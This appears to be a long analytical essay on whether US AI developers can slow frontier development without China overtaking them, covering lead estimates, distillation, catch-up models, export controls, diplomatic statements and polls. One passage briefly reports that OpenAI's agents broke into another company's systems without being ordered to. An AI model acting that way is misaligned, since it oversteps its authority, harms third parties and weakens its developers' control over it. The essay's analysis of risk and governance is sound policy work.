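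Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see training begin. The company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed it among the risks. Tech Trenches believed some delay had occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, but noted that only Anthropic could decide when its safety work was good enough to resume.

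Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, but the rise is weak evidence of their view of the delay itself, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. A profitable delay would be consistent with Amodei's race to the top, which requires responsible conduct to be profitable. Critics who say that Anthropic gains from looking responsible are describing the same mechanism less kindly. But a profitable delay can't show how the company would behave if caution meant a serious loss.

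Companies would lose little by keeping the commitments in the letters, endorsements and the White House accord, even if their rivals did nothing. Fixing security flaws costs money, but a company that fears theft would want to do it anyway. A company risks more by admitting evaluators, who may see its trade secrets, and Mowshowitz reports that in practice neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access of an employee. Companies gave up the most when they withheld a finished product or stopped important training, as in Anthropic's four months with Mythos, OpenAI's September pause, the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, and perhaps the six weeks before January.

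Competitors matched the less demanding commitments within hours or weeks, but none is known to have matched a demanding one in response to another company's example. The demanding measures count against a simple version of the objection, because both companies gave up something they valued without a promise from anyone. However, the companies avoided severe losses by resuming or by continuing to sell other products, so these cases have not yet been a hard test of premise 3, that those who stop lose to those who don't.

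Other critics thought commitments that require little of companies could do harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who warned that companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in Amodei's proposals would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

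Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. As a test, he suggested that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. Outsiders could observe the result, which they could not do with the delayed training run.

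## How long a lead lasts when the leader slows down

No AI company that held back in 2026 stopped long enough to show how soon a rival would overtake it, so researchers have had to estimate the time. Most of their work is about the United States and China, because Chinese developers are the closest competitors that an American safety law would not bind.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that if they slow by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, he called the argument that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down "absolutely correct".

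If a leader seven months ahead stops, the follower will catch up in seven months only if it covers the remaining distance as fast as the leader did. A lead is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, whereas catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that people usually quote the lead because catch-up time has to be forecast from assumptions about chips, talent and much else. A follower with few chips may need longer than the leader did. One that learns mainly by copying the leader will also slow down when the leader stops producing new work to copy.

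### How far Chinese models trail

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to a late-2026 analysis in ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, meaning that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did that long ago. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated the gap at three to six months, so China shows little sign of having narrowed it since.

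These figures are less exact than they look, because developers release models only every few weeks or months and the measured gap jumps with each release. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead until July, when Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 made the American AI community "a little bit afraid".

Epoch also dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk's analyst adds about two months to the lead. For example, Anthropic gave selected partners access to a preview of Mythos in April, two months before a model of that class was publicly released. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. A Chinese equivalent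 in December would be six months behind the public release but eight months behind the preview.

Claims that China has almost caught up often rest on test scores instead of how many months behind its models are. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises reporting by China's Global Times, cites a Stanford University index that puts the performance gap at 2.7 per cent. This doesn't contradict Epoch, because a model that is 2.7 per cent behind is also about six months behind if the leading models improve by a few per cent in half a year.

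### What the follower owes to the leader

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, has tried to estimate how far behind China would be without American help. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. If capabilities keep rising with computing power as they have in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

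Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defined distillation as prompting one model to generate outputs that can be used to train another. She described a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts to distill its models through over 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk also reports a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, disclosed in September and aimed at software engineering.

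Subtracting IFP's 6.5 months for distillation from its 13 months for compute gives roughly the lead that Epoch observes, but the estimates are sensitive to small changes. If hidden models put the true lead at nine months, distillation accounts for only four. The compute ratio matters even more. IFP's 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth about three and a quarter months. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage at 9 to 1 but says a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. At IFP's rate, the laboratory ratio is worth about six months, which is nearly the whole observed lead, so distillation would account for almost none of the difference.

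The evidence that followers copy leaders is stronger than the evidence on how much copying helps them catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed it was possible. ChinaTalk's analyst prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. A follower can read about methods that already work, hire people who know them, steal secrets, and buy older training data at a fraction of the original price. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes part of the lag to waiting for exclusive deals on such data to expire. If so, the lag would be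 a poor guide to the quality of Chinese research.

### Two kinds of slowdown

ChinaTalk's analysis applies these estimates to two policies. Under one, American laboratories accept limits on research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. The analyst expects this to shorten the lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a laboratory can give up a large share of its compute and fall back only a little. At IFP's rate, giving up half would set it back about three months, and giving up three quarters would set it back six and a half.

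The other policy lets laboratories keep building but makes them hold each new model back for longer while they test it. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap may stay the same or widen. This assumes that those developers copy mainly from released products. Spies and departing employees can pass on information before a release, and Parrack warns that a lead means little if a rival can steal the model itself. He thinks American laboratories are not on course to stop a determined state from doing so. Delaying release also doesn't prevent accidents inside the laboratory, which caused most of the alarm in 2026.

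Parrack argues that the United States can accept slower research as long as it keeps deploying AI widely. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments can't usefully run at once. An American laboratory could then match a Chinese rival's speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. He also doubts that racing is as fast as it seems, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

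Milder rules would shorten the lead far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main American safety bills then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and likely later demands perhaps another 1 per cent. Together they would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, which at IFP's rate is a loss of three days. The estimate covers disclosure and testing, but not the slowdown Amodei wants.

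### A model of leader and follower

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the idea of drafting a mathematical form. The follower advances in two ways, by its own research and by diffusion from the leader, and the amount it gains from diffusion is proportional to how far behind it is. In its simplest version,

dB/dt = a + δ(F − B)

where B is the follower's capability, F is the leader's, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the follower draws level, F − B is zero and only its own research remains.

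If the leader halts with a gap of G points, the follower catches up in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where a is the number of points the follower's own research adds each month and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With a gap of 100 points, a of 3.4 and δ of 13 per cent, the follower at first gains more than 16 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in about six months if it held. But the follower slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. After six months it is still 32 points behind and gaining only about 7.5 points a month, and it takes a full year to draw level. Amodei's budget would allow this leader to stop for six months, although it could stop for twelve before the follower caught up.

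In Gan's full model, the follower's research also speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. The table shows how long followers take to catch up when they start six months behind. The research speeds come from Gan, and the compute figures follow from his assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Share of its early progress that comes from the leader | Months to catch a halted leader |
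|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 |
| 100% | None | 4.4 |

A follower that is six months behind but has equal compute needs only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current position, because it has more chips now than the leader had when covering the same ground. Amodei's budget therefore allows the leader too much time against such a rival.

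Gan's main case, in the top row, assumes a weaker follower than most estimates of China suggest. With IFP's 16-fold disadvantage, the follower has about 6 per cent of the leader's compute and would take between nine and ten months to catch up. With Parrack's figure for individual laboratories, it would take about seven months. On either figure, the leader can stop for at least as long as its lead, but with much less time to spare than in Gan's main case.

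A leader is less likely to lose its lead by slowing down than by stopping. The follower overtakes only if the leader's research becomes slower than its own, which in the main case runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader normally uses half its compute for research and could cut that share to about 1 per cent without losing first place, but its lead would almost disappear. If it cut the share to 5 per cent, the time the follower would need to catch up after a halt would fall to as little as 4.5 months.

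### When a safety rule adds to the danger

In Gan's model, each country's AI also creates a monthly risk of catastrophe, which grows with the AI's capability and speed of progress and shrinks as the country's safety research accumulates. He assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under different policies for the leader when the follower races. In all but the last column, the danger ends when either country reaches AI that surpasses the best human scientists, for example because that country then makes its rival's AI safe.

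| Leader's policy | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total | Total if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Research cut to 5% of compute, safety raised to 25% | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Research may use only older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

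The last two policies would help a country that had no rival. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68. But when a follower is racing, both policies make the total risk higher than it would be with no rule. They slow the leader most at the end, when its models are most capable. The follower can then nearly catch up, and it spends longer with very powerful AI that it understands less well. A limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls at the most dangerous stage.

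Amodei's November plan would impose a wait before a new model may help build the next one. This wait resembles the rule about older models, and it could have the same fault if a competitor were close behind and the law did not reach it. We can't tell from Gan's percentages whether it would, because they depend on how long the wait is and how fast the rival moves.

The results are worse in the last column, where the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes. A year's pause then reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent. The chance falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 per cent if it instead adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. A leader that pauses therefore has a selfish reason to share its safety research with its rival.

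Very little in this model comes from measurement. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, though the lag is close to what Epoch observes. He assumed that compute doubles every six months and chose the rate of diffusion to fit the other numbers, and he calls the result illustrative. Since the 12 months are an assumption rather than a prediction, the model shows only that if China is six months behind and would need a year to catch up, most of its progress must come from the leader.

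Estimates of algorithmic progress provide a separate, rough check on how long a lead lasts. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the method. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in 8 to 12 months. But part of that fall comes from the leader's own discoveries and would slow if the leader stopped. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some assumptions can also shift such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

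### Where these estimates could fail

If diffusion is weaker than Gan supposes, catch-up time could be longer or shorter, depending on why. If American companies block diffusion, the follower slows and the leader gains time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. But if researchers have overestimated diffusion and Chinese developers have been making their own progress, those developers will keep most of their speed when the Americans stop, and catch-up time could be six months or less.

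ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now try to block distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and watching for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Coding is also hard to protect, because customers have to see the code, and a developer can train on it without knowing the reasoning behind it.

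Some Chinese developers deny that they depend on American models. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture, not to distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). DeepSeek has made real advances in efficiency. But according to ChinaTalk, Anson Ho of Epoch sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find such improvements faster, because they can run fewer experiments. The evidence isn't enough to say confidently how much of China's progress came from invention and how much from copying. A new release could involve both if it has an original design but was trained partly on the outputs of another developer's model.

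Others think the lead matters less than both sides assume. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in the best models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should matter so little by comparison. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are becoming commodities. On one leaderboard in April 2026, four of the six most-used models were Chinese, largely because they were cheap. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of a year or two in models while putting AI into factories and drones sooner than the Americans.

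If these critics are right, premise 3 is weaker for frontier research than for deployment. A country would lose little by delaying its next model if it kept installing the current one, but it could lose more from heavy rules on how businesses use AI. The critics' argument fails if some future model is so powerful that a few months' advantage outweighs everything else, and advocates of racing usually have such a model in mind.

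### A lead that never feels large enough

Even an exact measurement might not change policy. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from their policies that the implicit answer was always "the larger, the better".

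Qian uses the phrase the "but China" bundle for the Chinese strengths that people cite when tests show the United States ahead. She grants that some are real but thinks they have little bearing on a slowdown, because people mistake resources for capabilities and government plans for results. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn more power into useful computing without advanced chips. It trains many engineers, yet of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Its surveillance produces a great deal of data, but laboratories in both countries do their early training mostly on the same internet data, and later training needs specialised data that Chinese firms still buy.

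Similar estimates of the gap can support opposite policies. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, then responsible for AI at the White House, said that America was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", whereas ChinaTalk's analyst considers a similar lead enough to allow a slowdown. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set a target of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but did not say how much of that lead the United States should then use to proceed more cautiously.

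Qian's explanation is partly psychological, but some of the anxiety is more justified than she allows, because hidden models, theft and sudden releases make the gap uncertain. Still, a government can never be certain of its lead, and if it refuses to say how large a lead would be enough, no evidence about China can satisfy it.

### Slowing the follower with export controls

Amodei and Anthropic want to allow more time for a slowdown by holding China back, chiefly with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In Gan's main case, such controls help less than protecting secrets. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds only a month and a half to its catch-up time, because most of its progress comes from diffusion. Controls would matter more against a follower that relied mainly on its own research.

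The American government tightened the controls in late 2026. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centres to rent chips that they could not legally buy. VOA reports that a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, covers overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Some existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, under guidance issued on 1 December, and officials will decide case by case. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* adds that several bills to restrict China further are before Congress, and that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced technology on 30 November to track where its chips are.

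According to Mint, IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips provide another fifth. If the United States could stop both completely, it would remove up to 45 per cent of the supply, which at IFP's rate equals roughly three months of lead. Some effects have already appeared. Z.ai's next large model, due in November, is late, and a source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's president also expects slower training.

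The controls probably won't cut Chinese companies off from foreign chips completely. Middlemen may rent computing capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip that Washington allows China to buy, to encourage the use of domestic chips. But domestic supply is still small. An analysis cited by Anthropic puts the total processing performance of Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

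A more serious objection is that controls make it harder to persuade China to slow down too. Sputnik quotes Chinese commentators who see the calls for a slowdown, together with tighter chip controls, as a plan to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." State media have their own reasons to print this, but others share the suspicion. A commentary from Fudan University concluded that an American memorandum on distillation was meant to keep access to AI in line with American interests. The commentators had some basis for the connection they drew, since Amodei's essay proposed that the United States slow down only as far as its lead allowed, while keeping that lead as large as possible.

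Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks with China about safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider lead makes the follower slightly keener to race but also less likely to win, which gives limited support to each side. Gan adds, in an analysis of agreements, that a weaker follower takes longer to gain from cheating. This helps only if China signs an agreement, and a government that thinks the other side wants it permanently behind has little reason to sign.

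## What governments and the public say they would do

The objection that rivals would carry on is a prediction about what other governments would do. The American and Chinese governments have said a good deal about this in public since September 2026. Officials can bluff or change their minds, but their statements at least suggest the terms on which each side might slow down.

### Washington wants safeguards that cost no lead

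President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay the day after it appeared. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just warned that nothing else would matter if Beijing took the lead, according to a paraphrase in La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU. de usar un “manual de Guerra* (2026). Two days after Trump spoke, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

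All three were arguing against stopping alone. Their remarks leave open what the United States should do if China offered to slow down at the same time, and the answer distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game.

Later that month, as he prepared to receive China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). His administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. By November he had moved a little. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he told a television reporter that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him telling the press at the White House that "whoever wins SI wins".

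Bessent has said that laboratories should answer for what they create. But he told CNBC in November that the United States "must stay ahead", because attacks using AI come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

The administration accepts safeguards that don't reduce the American lead, such as the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, but it has not accepted a limit on how fast those companies may advance. Trump's tone changed over ten weeks, during which OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and Trump met Xi twice. Nobody outside the White House can say which of these events changed his tone, or whether the next incident will change it further. A forecast of American policy based only on his September remarks would have missed the talk of joint rules.

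### Beijing objects to the terms

China's Foreign Ministry replied to the call for a slowdown on 14 September without accepting or refusing it. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

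The state press was more forthcoming. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in a tabloid belonging to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected to the order of his steps, in which the United States would first cut off China's chip supply to widen the gap, and only then negotiate. The commentary acknowledged the danger, listing runaway technology among the challenges facing all of humanity, and argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely.

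Hu Xijin, a widely read commentator and former editor of the Global Times, went further in granting good faith. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026), he wrote that he believed Amodei really wanted to reduce the risk, but also openly and strongly wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. He argued that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, so a Chinese reader has to ask what Washington would do with a slowdown.

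Li Yuhua raised a more awkward objection in a Huxiu commentary, *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026). He compared the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. He wrote that if a joint slowdown relied on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside inspectors, existing American standards might become the template for international rules and limit China's ability to catch up. Dropping the export controls would not answer this objection, because it concerns verification itself, at least when the other side writes the tests.

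Some Chinese officials favour some limits on AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system "for preventing and managing AI security risks", according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. At Davos in January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang argued for safety as a way to go faster, comparing it to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence.

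Several of China's best-known scientists have called for further limits on AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met Western colleagues in Beijing. The group called for international red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation with the United States as promising.

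Chinese companies say they intend to carry on. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think-tank, argued against a ban on superintelligence partly by citing Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. Roussel and colleagues report that Wu had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. His announcement is good evidence for premise 1, that some capable rival will pursue the technology if nothing changes, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba would continue if Beijing, which has disciplined the company before, told it to stop.

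China has thus rejected a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Neither China nor the United States is known to have offered the other a slowdown on equal terms, so China's reaction to the September proposal is weak evidence of how it would answer such an offer.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

At the Washington summit in September, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides were discussing such a channel to communicate about rogue AI agents and cyberattacks by groups that no state controls.

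Neither measure restricts anything or requires companies to slow down, test models or disclose capabilities. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement gave the channel no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The announcement also did not say which agencies would run the channel, according to the news site Arab 48.

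The channel could still be useful. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, though nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. If a similar group of agents entered a Chinese network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A call from Washington might help, if Beijing believed it.

Talks have continued since. China's Commerce Ministry says the two countries held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations at the eighth round, in the United States (Global Times (2026)). Including AI in trade talks makes it easier to exchange safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips. That could help produce an agreement, but it also means a dispute over tariffs could end one.

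The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November came closer to a restriction. Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The first formula covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, while the other two cover only major actions. One officer could satisfy the last by approving an offensive and leaving the machines to conduct it. China's official news agency quoted Xi as saying, more broadly, that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how it would monitor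 compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On any reading, the understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not restrict AI development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". Both countries could train superintelligence as fast as they liked and still keep the agreement. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this understanding extends the idea to conventional forces. Both governments probably gave up little, because generals have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that can start a battle by itself. For the question of who would carry on, the understanding matters mainly as evidence that the two leaders can agree on something about AI while each suspects the other of seeking dominance.

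### Why each may sincerely expect the other to carry on

Some of what both sides say is bargaining, though the leaders may also mean it. A government that wants American chips gains by calling chip controls the obstacle to cooperation, and a president who swears he will never slow down may win better terms for agreeing to slow down.

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 to describe how states that want only to be safe come to threaten each other. When one state acts to protect itself, it makes a second state less safe. The second responds in kind, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

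Bessent defends the American lead because he wants the most capable models in American hands as protection against cyberattacks. But a model that can find flaws in American software before an attacker does can also find them in Chinese software, and the Chinese government cannot tell which use the Americans intend. If it responds by pushing its own laboratories to move faster, the United States will have to defend itself against more dangerous Chinese models.

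In a column published the day before his reply to Amodei, Hu listed American statements that alarmed him. He wrote that the CIA's deputy director had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage, and that a former White House official had discussed destroying Chinese data centres to prevent China from reaching AGI first, in a think-tank report. Hu may have been unfair to the speakers, but a Chinese official who read the same list would have trouble believing that Washington's intentions were purely defensive. American officials similarly find it hard to see Chinese distillation of American models as ordinary competition.

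Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's preparations for defence from preparations for attack. If they can tell, a state that wants only safety can choose plainly defensive weapons, such as fixed fortifications, and its neighbours can relax. Defensive and offensive work on AI is hard to tell apart, for much the same reason that Joy gave when he warned that forbidden work in the new technologies would look like legitimate work. It isn't known whether AI will make attacking easier than defending. It may help defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, or the reverse.

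Measures that look hostile also reveal little about a rival's motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official thinks the United States is equally likely to want safety or dominance. He puts the probability that it would tighten chip controls at 95 per cent if it wanted dominance and 80 per cent if it wanted safety. If it does tighten them, he should raise his estimate that it wants dominance only from 50 to 54 per cent. A sacrifice, such as halting an important project, would be stronger evidence. If the probability of a halt were 40 per cent for a United States that wanted safety and 10 per cent for one that wanted dominance, seeing it happen should lower his estimate from 50 to 20 per cent.

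Observers may see a pause as a sign of technical failure rather than a sacrifice. Hu, for example, thought the Americans had called for a slowdown because they had run into a problem they could not solve.

Chinese commentators also object that rivals would carry on, but for them the rival is the United States. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down", in an article by Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. OpenAI's pauses in August and September proved him wrong about the American companies, though he may be right about the American government. In the same article Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute under China's Commerce Ministry, said that Americans always expect others to treat them as they would treat others, a criticism that also fits Ma's prediction fairly well.

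Misunderstanding is the problem only if both sides would prefer to stop together, a case Roussel and colleagues call Trust. If one side would rather win than pause together, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance will not remove that fear. A president who says "Whoever wins AI wins" could fear defeat or want victory, and Trump has given reasons to suspect both.

### What the public says

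Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more rational because fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 2025 polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the second figure, but that poll dates from May 2023, and its 61 per cent agreed only that AI poses risks to humanity, which people can believe while opposing a ban. The polls also asked different questions, so they can't show that fear is growing.

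Several American surveys have asked more directly about speed. The AI Policy Institute, a think-tank that favours regulation, commissioned the first two in the table from YouGov. Gallup ran the third with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The Future of Life Institute published the fourth, the source of the 64 per cent figure. The choices are shortened in the table.

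| Date and sample | First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, about 1,000 voters | Slow down AI development | Speed it up | 72% to 8% |
| June 2024, about 1,000 people | Use America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| April–May 2025, about 3,100 adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if development is slower | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
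| September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | Fast, unregulated development | 64% to 5% |

Only the question from June 2024 mentions China. In that question, 50 per cent supported caution and 23 per cent supported speed, compared with 72 and 8 per cent in the same institute's question from the year before. Rivalry evidently matters to some people, though caution still has about twice as much support as speed. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in much more than the mention of China.

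The cautious option in that question has America enforce restraint on every country, including China, so people who chose it might well oppose stopping alone. To measure the effect of China's participation on support, a pollster could ask half the sample whether the United States should stop, and ask the other half the same question after telling them to assume that China will carry on. If support were much lower in the second group, that would show that the public favours restraint only if China stops too.

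The Gallup survey is another reason to expect a divided answer. About four in five respondents accepted slower development for the sake of safety, and about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so well over half must have given both answers. They may not see a conflict, or they may assume that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

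In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about military AI and China. They asked whether the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of a worse arms race. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average people agreed weakly with both statements, and 29 per cent of them agreed with each. Respondents who had first read a short article about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperation than with investment. A presidential speech about losing to China could presumably move opinion back towards investment.

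Evidence from outside the United States is more scattered. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of about 2,300 British adults, commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent favoured a law against developing AI "smarter than humans". Britain has no laboratory that could win the race by itself, so its public would give up less by stopping than Americans would.

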